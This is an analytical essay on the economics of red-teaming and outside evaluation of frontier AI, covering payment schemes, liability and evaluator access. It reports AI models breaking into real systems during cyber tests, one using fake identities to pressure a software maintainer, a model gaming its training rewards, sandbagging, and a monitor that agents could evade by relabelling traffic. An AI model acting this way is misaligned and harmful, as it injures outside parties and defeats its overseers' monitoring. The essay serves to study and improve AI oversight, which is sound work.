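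## Red-teaming when quality cannot be observed

A human-data company can check its graders with hidden questions whose answers it already knows. A developer that hires a red team has no answer key, because it is paying the team to find flaws that nobody knows about yet. If the team reports no serious findings, the developer cannot tell from the report whether the model is safe or the search was weak.

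Economists call this kind of service a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973 and applied it to repairs. A driver whose car runs well after a garage replaces a part still doesn't know whether the old part was faulty.

### What a clean report is worth

Let *f* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a serious flaw, and *s* the chance that the team finds the flaw if there is one. After a clean report, the chance that the model has a flaw is:

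*f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *f*]

Suppose a careful team would find the flaw 90% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time (both figures are invented).

| Chance of a flaw before testing | After a clean report from the careful team | After a clean report from the careless team |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 95% | 66% | 93% |

The second row is probably closer to the truth for leading models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. A clean report on such a model is therefore mostly a reason to doubt the testers. A developer that initially thought its team equally likely to be careful or careless should put the chance of carelessness at 83% after a clean report.

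Testers can give more information by measuring how hard a model is to break. AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page, offers a similar measure of effort. But a slow team makes a model look robust, so these figures are most useful for comparing models attacked by the same team.

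A later failure can expose a weak search, though sometimes only by luck. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on a review of 141,006 test runs and described three cases in which the company's models had broken into real organisations' systems. The review had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

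A developer can also test a red team by planting flaws for it to find. AISI has used an "auditing game" of this kind to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Suppose the team finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 others. If it also found 80% of the real flaws, there were about 15 real flaws, and about three remain. The estimate is too optimistic if the real flaws are harder to find than the planted ones, and a developer cannot plant a kind of flaw that it has never thought of.

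### Paying by the hour, by the finding or by fixed fee

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled the problem that drug companies face when they pay contractors only for work they can measure. In the most extreme version of the model, a worker has two tasks, and his employer can measure only one of them. He has no preference between them and would do a reasonable amount of work for a flat wage. Even a small bonus for the measured task would draw all his effort to it, so an employer that needs both tasks done should pay no bonus.

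A developer can count a red team's findings but cannot easily measure how widely the team searched. Suppose it pays $5,000 for each valid flaw. A tester can find a flaw of a familiar kind every 10 hours, while a serious flaw of a new kind takes 100 hours on average. The tester therefore earns $500 an hour from familiar flaws and $50 an hour from new ones, and the developer would have to pay $50,000 for a new flaw to match the hourly rate for familiar ones. Even then, a freelancer who spent 40 hours looking for a new kind of flaw would have about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing and going unpaid. The developer also rates a flaw's severity after reading the report, when it has a financial reason to call the flaw minor.

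Paying per finding also leaves the developer unable to tell whether anyone looked, because researchers who find nothing usually send no report. Bounties therefore work better as a post-release addition to a planned search than as a substitute for one.

Hourly pay gives testers no reason to prefer easy findings, but it rewards slow work, and the developer pays for every fruitless hour. A fixed fee rewards stopping early. If the fee is $100,000 and each hour costs the testing firm $200, the firm keeps $50,000 after 250 hours but only $20,000 after 400. Holmström and Milgrom's argument implies that either method is better than bounties for an open-ended search if the testers care about doing the work well or about being hired again.

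The developer can also inspect the work itself. Gray Swan gives clients reproducible transcripts and raw data on its attempts, which makes it harder to hide that a team stopped early or skipped an area. It is much harder to tell from these records whether the attempts were imaginative, and there may be too many transcripts to read. Irregular, a security-testing company, runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The models acted outside the test environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Someone who read 100 random transcripts of these simulations would have had at most a 1% chance of seeing a case.

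Developers' own policies also concentrate on dangers that are easy to list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, for instance through open-ended red-teaming. A company may do more than it promises in writing, but one that bases its testing contracts on such a policy will pay for testing for known risks and little else.

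### Specialist firms and in-house teams

A specialist can spread the cost of a test over many clients. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale developed with the US government's AI testing centre and ran on about 30 models. If each question cost $1,000 to write and review (an invented figure), the set would cost $600,000, or about $20,000 per model. A developer that built it to test one model would pay the full amount. Gray Swan similarly collects attacks from more than 15,000 red-teamers, adapts them to each client's model and shows the client how its model compares with others.

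Models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests, so Scale keeps its chemistry questions private. Each additional user makes a leak more likely, which limits how widely a test can be reused. Replacing a leaked test means paying the full cost of writing a new one.

When several developers use the same specialist's tests, a fault found in one developer's test could also affect the others. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular had left internet access open by mistake, and in one scenario it had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single underlying issue, but a critic quoted by The Record objected that incidents with a shared cause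 are still separate incidents.

Testing contracts usually deal with one engagement at a time, so they don't cover this risk. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion piece, proposes requiring evaluators to notify every customer whose tests used a faulty configuration, and to keep records that let them trace past runs. These clauses would help a buyer learn that an old result was unreliable, though they wouldn't make the quality of a search visible.

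Outsiders are most useful when they search differently from the in-house team. If an in-house team finds 70% of serious flaws, a second team with the same methods may find the same 70%, while an equally good team with unrelated methods would find 70% of the remainder, raising the total to 91%. Anthropic similarly says it uses outside partners because their scenarios are more varied than those it could build alone. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders can help in classified or highly specialised fields where a developer lacks data or expertise, though few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely.

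In-house teams know the system better than outside teams do and can test it throughout development. Companies are expanding them partly to find weaknesses during training and fix them before release, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February, when staff noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards. They discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had encouraged the behaviour. An outside team that arrived shortly before release would have found the problem too late for such a simple fix. Despite knowing the system better, Anthropic's own reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

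Some companies have bought testing firms. Cisco, which makes its own security models, acquired the AI-testing company Robust Intelligence in 2024, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses. But Irregular and Gray Swan test unreleased models for several competing developers. A developer that bought either firm would probably drive away its rivals' business, as Meta's investment in Scale threatened to do, and so lose much of the experience that makes a specialist valuable. It would also gain little control over quality, since a red-teamer's judgement is no easier to check once she is an employee.

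Developers have therefore kept much of this work in-house, as the theory predicts for services that are hard to measure. But they also buy searches by people who didn't build the system, which employees cannot supply.

### When several developers release at once

Demand for outside testers peaks in the weeks before a release. Suppose five developers each need two weeks of testing every eight weeks, and an evaluator has two teams that can each handle one job at a time. The developers need 1.25 teams on average, or 62.5% of the evaluator's capacity, which seems sufficient.

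If their timing is random, however, at least three developers need testing at once in about 10% of weeks, and the evaluator has no work in 24% of weeks. A developer is more likely to notice the queue than the idle weeks, because it looks for a team only when it needs one. In a week when it needs testing, there is a 26% chance that at least two of the other four do too.

Collisions become more common when competitors respond to each other's releases:

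| Timing of releases | Share of time with more than two jobs |
|---|---|
| All five independent | 10% |
| Two developers always release together | 16% |
| Three developers always release together | 25% |

A third team would reduce the first figure to under 2%, but average utilisation would fall to 42%. The new team would have work only 10% of the time. If it cost $40,000 a week (an invented figure), the evaluator would have to charge about $386,000 for each week the team worked. The five developers could instead each pay a retainer of $416,000 a year to keep the team available. The largest developers could easily afford this, so a shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

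Without a third team, the evaluator has to delay some jobs or shorten them. If three developers share two teams equally, each gets about nine days of work instead of fourteen. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers in 2026 were getting days instead of weeks to do their work. Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Overlapping releases alone would rarely cause cuts this deep, so developers' own deadlines probably cause much of the shortage. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames the fact that developers give access voluntarily, which makes it hard for evaluators to insist on more time.

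More testers would not solve the problem if they had too little computing capacity. Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. The runs in which Anthropic's models reached the internet lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. At 10 hours a run, a tester can fit seven consecutive runs into 72 hours, so completing 2,000 would require running 286 at once. If the connection allowed only 50 at once, the tester would complete 350. AISI has also found that giving a model more computing power during a test changes how much ability it shows, so a tight cap can make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

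Evaluators have to build harder tests because leading models get high scores on many existing ones. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a popular security test that used serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, in a market where governments also bid. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model, and it would lose much of its value once the software's makers fixed the flaws. Splitting the cost among several developers would help, but the evaluator would have to pay for the test before it knew how many would use it.

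Public funding can support capacity that would be too expensive for a business to keep idle. The British government has backed AISI, which has about 100 employees, with £360 million, while AISI's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for 2026. Even a well-funded institute can face a queue if several companies finish their models in the same month.

One AI company dismissed Canal's concern about cost and suggested that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. Such a test could harm people not involved in it.

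### Who pays if a test causes harm?

In July 2026, AISI ran 122 trials of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the trials. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the trials within an hour. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

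If there had been victims, they could have blamed either AISI or the developer. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and ran the tests with the developers' misuse filters switched off. It had not told the models to use the internet only for downloading tools, and it had no live monitoring designed for the exercise. In some trials, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

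The model's behaviour suggests that responsibility lies with the developer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports a simulated replay of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic at first described the incidents at Irregular as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but by September it had concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. However, evaluators are looking for this kind of behaviour, so they cannot rely on the model to be safe. AISI (2026) has since accepted that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

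The law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI companies strictly liable, that is, to make them pay however careful they had been (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). A victim would instead have to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and a court could divide responsibility among several companies. Calo argues that criminal liability would require a company to have been at least reckless (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026).

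American judges sometimes assess reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the likely loss. Suppose live monitoring costs $50 a run and would prevent any harm. At the upper limit of Irregular's estimate, 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, so monitoring is worthwhile if the average loss from such a run exceeds $500,000. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, and at that rate the threshold falls to $239.

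AISI is a British body, and English courts weigh similar considerations less formally. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An evaluator that took the same risk now would find it much harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Official guidance also makes ignorance a weaker defence. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced AI, including strict limits on network access, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A court could still treat these practices as evidence of what a careful evaluator does.

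Developers and evaluators can also settle some of the responsibility between themselves. Anthropic's prompts told its models that Irregular's test environment had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding and acknowledged both companies could have caught it. It then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked evaluators working with reduced safeguards to keep tests offline by default, confirm each task is solvable, state its limits and monitor it live. An evaluator that ignored these conditions would be easier to blame, but following them takes time, which evaluators are already short of.

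An incident is expensive for an evaluator even if nobody sues. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour. A small company would have to do this work while also losing business.

Making evaluators liable for all the harm they cause would not necessarily make testing safer. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets expects to earn $500,000 from a test that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so a firm that had to pay in full would refuse the job. But this firm can lose only its $5 million, so its expected loss is $50,000. It may accept the job and spend too little on precautions, leaving victims to bear most of the damage if it occurs.

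Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, provided it doesn't leave a gap in liability. To close the gap, someone else has to compensate the victims when a careful auditor still causes harm. The developer is the obvious candidate because it profits from the model and can usually afford to pay or insure. But a developer that bears the whole loss will also want more control over how evaluators test its models.

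## Confidential information and the limits of access

Evaluators do better work when they have more access to a model, the people who built it and the developer's documents. But the same information could help a competitor catch up or an attacker get past the model's safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes developers restricting access over security concerns, which leaves evaluators unable to do their job properly.

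Other suppliers also have access to confidential information. A cloud company stores the developer's model. A human-data company sees which questions the model gets wrong and how the developer wants graders to mark the answers, which reveals what the developer is trying to improve.

### How secrets escape

A supplier can expose a developer's secrets in three ways:

- *A rival owns part of the supplier.* The owner has a reason to want the information and may have enough influence to get it.
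- *The supplier works for several rivals.* Its staff may carry knowledge from one customer to the next without meaning to. A red-teamer who learns at one company why a safeguard fails cannot forget it when she tests another company's model.
- *Someone breaks into the supplier.* An honest supplier with no ties to a rival can still lose its customers' data.

A developer can avoid a supplier that a rival owns, but it would struggle to find an experienced evaluator that has no other clients. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public version.

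Buying from several suppliers protects a developer from hold-up but makes a breach more likely. If each supplier has a 3% chance of a serious breach in a year (an invented figure), and the breaches are unrelated, a developer that gives the same material to ten suppliers faces a 26% chance that at least one will have one that year.

### Meta's investment in Scale

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, then one of the largest human-data companies. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Developers had used Scale for years, even though it also worked for their rivals. The deal was close to a natural experiment because it gave one of those rivals a large stake in Scale but initially left its graders, software and contracts largely unchanged.

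Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, 17% of Scale's revenue, and had expected to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly pulling back. OpenAI ended its work with Scale too, but said it had begun doing so months earlier. Scale said it remained independent and would continue to protect customers' data. In July it dismissed about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with about 500 contractors. Its new chief executive said the company had expanded too quickly.

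Competitors reported an immediate benefit, though they had an interest in making the exodus sound large. Handshake's chief executive told Time that demand had tripled overnight, and Labelbox's told Reuters that he expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue.

Customers left Scale soon after Meta, a rival of theirs, bought a stake in it, but no public evidence suggests that Meta saw any customer's data. Some may have left for reasons other than confidentiality, such as not wanting to pay a company whose profits would partly go to Meta, or expecting Scale to get worse without Wang. Scale was already falling behind Surge, which earned more than it did in 2024. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported that some of Meta's own researchers preferred data from Surge and Mercor because they thought Scale's was of lower quality, which Meta disputed. Confidentiality cannot explain that preference,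 since Meta partly owned Scale.

It is also hard to say how much business Scale would have kept without the deal. Its competitors are a poor comparison, because some of their growth came from the customers Scale lost.

Still, the speed of Google's reported reaction suggests that ownership mattered. Developers had been willing to share a supplier with their rivals, but several drew back when one of those rivals bought a large stake in it. As with chip designers and TSMC, developers seem to care more about what the supplier stands to gain from a secret than about how valuable the secret is.

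Developers tolerate much closer ties between their suppliers and their competitors when they buy compute. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX and Google, which both sell competing models. One reason is that a developer can move grading work to Surge or Mercor fairly quickly but may need a year or more to replace a large cluster. Customers therefore left Scale partly because it was easy to switch.

### The breach at Mercor

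The best-documented breach at a human-data company in 2026 was at Mercor. It began in March, when attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to TechCrunch, and a hacking group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor and that other developers were checking what the attackers might have learned about their training methods.

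A developer that inspected only Mercor's own software might have missed this weakness. To find it, the developer would also have had to examine the tools Mercor used and how quickly Mercor installed new versions of them.

Mercor kept growing quickly even though Meta's suspension became indefinite. Customers may forgive a breach more readily than ownership by a rival, because a supplier can repair a breach but usually cannot change who owns it. But demand for expert work was growing so fast that Mercor could have lost a lot of business and still grown.

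Attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access only to models available to any customer, and had later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more dangerous, which is why developers care so much about what kind of access they grant.

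### What evaluators can conclude from each kind of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only what the model produces. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and the ability to retrain the model. The table adds ordinary use of a released model, and access to the documents and staff that an evaluator may need to assess the company itself.

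| Access | What the evaluator sees | What it can conclude | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The released product with its safeguards | Whether customers can get harmful answers | Little that customers cannot already find |
| Black-box, before release | Answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or without safeguards | Whether the model shows a dangerous ability in the tests | Harmful answers and ways around safeguards |
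| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely a rare answer is | Details of the model's design |
| White-box | All internal values, with the ability to retrain the model | What abilities further training could bring out | The model itself |
| Internal documents | Test results, incident reports, risk analyses | Whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims | Research methods and plans |
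| Staff and live systems | Interviews, meetings, monitoring tools | Whether safeguards work in practice | Unwritten know-how |

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin. A tester using the released product cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is following its safety training. Testing a version trained not to refuse would help answer that. If that version gave a poor explanation, its written reasoning might show whether it was withholding a better one. An evaluator with white-box access could also briefly train the model on similar questions to see whether it had the knowledge.

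Grey-box access helps testers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability of each word in that answer and multiply the probabilities to calculate how likely the answer is, even if it never appears in testing.

These probabilities can also reveal part of the model's design. Before choosing a word, a typical language model represents its current state as a list of *d* numbers, then uses a fixed linear calculation to turn that list into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible words. The sets of scores can therefore vary in only *d* independent ways. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this to work out the width, *d*, of several commercial models through their public interfaces. A competitor could not rebuild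 a model from its width, but would learn something the developer had chosen to keep secret.

An evaluator with access to documents can check a developer's arguments as well as test its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February analysis of the risks from automating AI research and found that the analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem, which testing the model could not have uncovered, was a staff survey whose small sample and broad questions provided little evidence about the overall risk.

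Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information, for a model much more capable than the last. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. They believe the levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access but does not define it in practical terms.

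Time can limit an evaluation at any level of access, since even white-box access is of little use to a team that has no time to design an experiment. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the longest category in the taxonomy is more than 20 working days.

### Matching safeguards to risks

Hurel and colleagues approach the same problem from the security side. Their access–risk matrix sets six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

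- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that outlasts the evaluation

Each combination has a severity rating, so that a developer can fix a specific risk instead of refusing access altogether. For example, an account that closes automatically prevents access from outlasting the evaluation, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from emailing a file to the wrong person. The study also assigns each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both, so that neither can assume the other is responsible.

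The ratings come from three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They are informed opinions about what could go wrong and don't measure how often it does. Google supported the project and developers took part, but so did evaluators, who would suffer if the risks were exaggerated.

### Working inside the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that having evaluators work in the developer's office is in some ways safer than giving them remote access. A remote evaluator usually needs credentials that work over the internet, which a thief can steal. An embedded evaluator can use a company laptop in a supervised room, and the company can record what she opens and check what she takes away. Experts in American patent cases already read source code on the owner's secured computers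 and leave without copies.

The main difficulty is that embedded evaluators also learn things by accident. They may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, and employees may tell them more over lunch than they would write in a document. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating evaluators from unrelated work and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, embedded evaluators might be less likely than employees to carry secrets to a rival, because many employees can join one without waiting.

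Early trials found problems that remote testers would probably have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could change the label with a single setting and avoid monitoring entirely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

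Working in a developer's office does not guarantee deep access, however. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a longer exercise at OpenAI, in which an employee from each organisation spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

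### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

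Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require "narrowly defined" redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Earlier in the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms at least partly meet the last request.

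METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

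SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and talking to Hugging Face. It describes its partnerships, other than the one with METR, as at an early stage.

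First-tier reviews are weaker evidence for the public, even if the evaluator is honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five of them unfavourable, and the developer blocks three of those five. The public then sees seven reviews, only two of them unfavourable. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked any, but a reader cannot rule it out without knowing how many reviews took place.

Excluding model architecture could also matter for safety. Many monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning, for example, so an evaluator would want to know if a new design let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR might notice the effects in tests but could not check the design directly.

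### The redacted report of November 2026

METR published a much larger assessment of Anthropic on November 5, but it does not directly test the October terms. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the project had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Under the project's looser rules, described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information.

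METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on this for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR's list of the evidence it saw, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included test scores for unreleased models, computing use, staff numbers and internal surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

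METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. It guessed that AI caused most of the increase, perhaps 80%, and saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year.

The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers could still see an estimate, based on benchmark scores, of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR could use the private evidence to choose among these figures, but readers had to rely on METR's judgement, in its words, "more than we consider ideal".

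Even so, the public learned something from METR's access that it would not have learned from Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to a factor of two.

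METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the public version of the risk report would have had much less basis for either judgement.

The October terms would have produced a fuller report only if the permitted redactions are narrow. UA.News lists three categories: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic would have struggled to justify removing figures on staff productivity or computing use under any of them. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that developers also be allowed to redact commercially sensitive information. If the agreement includes that category,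 Anthropic could have removed most of the same material.

METR's right to challenge redactions would have helped somewhat in either case. In March, it had already read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI and publicly assessed whether the company had good reasons for its redactions (METR, 2026). Readers can use such an assessment to judge whether to be suspicious, but they still don't see the missing evidence.

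### The case for secrecy and the replies

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If rapid progress is dangerous, a report that helps every developer speed up makes the danger worse. This argument does not depend on Anthropic's profits, so someone who cares only about safety should also take it seriously.

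The risk of helping competitors justifies secrecy about methods much better than secrecy about results. A rival could use a description of how Anthropic trains its models, but would gain much less from learning that research had become 1.97 times as fast. Methods and results are sometimes hard to separate, since a chart of where progress came from also shows a competitor where to look. And because the same redactions protect both the public and Anthropic's business, nobody outside can tell which reason decided a borderline case.

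The argument also applies mainly to publication, and is a much weaker reason for a developer to keep evaluators out. Suppose 300 employees know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year (both figures are invented). The company should then expect three leaks a year, and six equally careful evaluators would raise that to 3.06. Evaluators who also worked with competitors would add more risk, but a developer can reduce that risk by having different people assigned to different companies.

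An evaluator's written record of a company's weaknesses creates a legal risk, because a court may order the company to hand it over. A court ordered the American bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for inspection therefore accepts a risk that its less open competitors avoid.

Other critics doubt that even full access would be enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He argued that METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners weakened its own case, because large banks have whole teams of them.

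Past projects suggest how much six people can do in a year. If each works 46 weeks, they have 276 person-weeks. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks and the March test of Anthropic's monitoring took three, so if they did nothing else, they could complete about ten projects the size of the first or 92 the size of the second. That is enough to investigate a list of important questions and find serious faults, but too little to support a claim that the rest of the company is sound, especially as Anthropic keeps changing its systems.

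The number of inspectors is not the only thing that matters. Each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, fewer than the number of evaluators Anthropic has. But a nuclear plant changes slowly, and its inspectors work from detailed rules about what the plant must do. METR has to decide what to look for and also determine whether it is there.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously inside developers and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They say developers should be able to redact only narrow categories of information, and evaluators should explain whether the redactions affect their conclusions. They also suggest that an evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body if a developer fails to resolve a particularly serious problem.

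Zvi similarly suggests that Congress should demand the full version of the November assessment. Officials could then check METR's reasoning without giving Anthropic's competitors information that would help them. The officials would need enough expertise to understand the evidence, and thieves could target their computers too.

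## Independence when the developer chooses and pays

When a developer redacts an evaluator's evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. Under the developer-pays model, the developer does both. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and some developers fund organisations that test their models.

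### Advice and assurance

A developer can pay an evaluator for advice on improving a model or for assurance meant to convince people outside the company. Both jobs may involve the same tests and staff, but different people rely on the result.

A developer that buys advice has good reason to want accurate advice. If it tells a red team to skip the hardest attacks, it will release a more vulnerable model and face the consequences. The developer's control over the work is mostly useful, because it knows which parts of the system it is worried about. It can also keep the report private without misleading anyone. But its interest in accuracy is limited because other people bear some of the harm from a bad model, and a manager close to a deadline may prefer not to know about problems.

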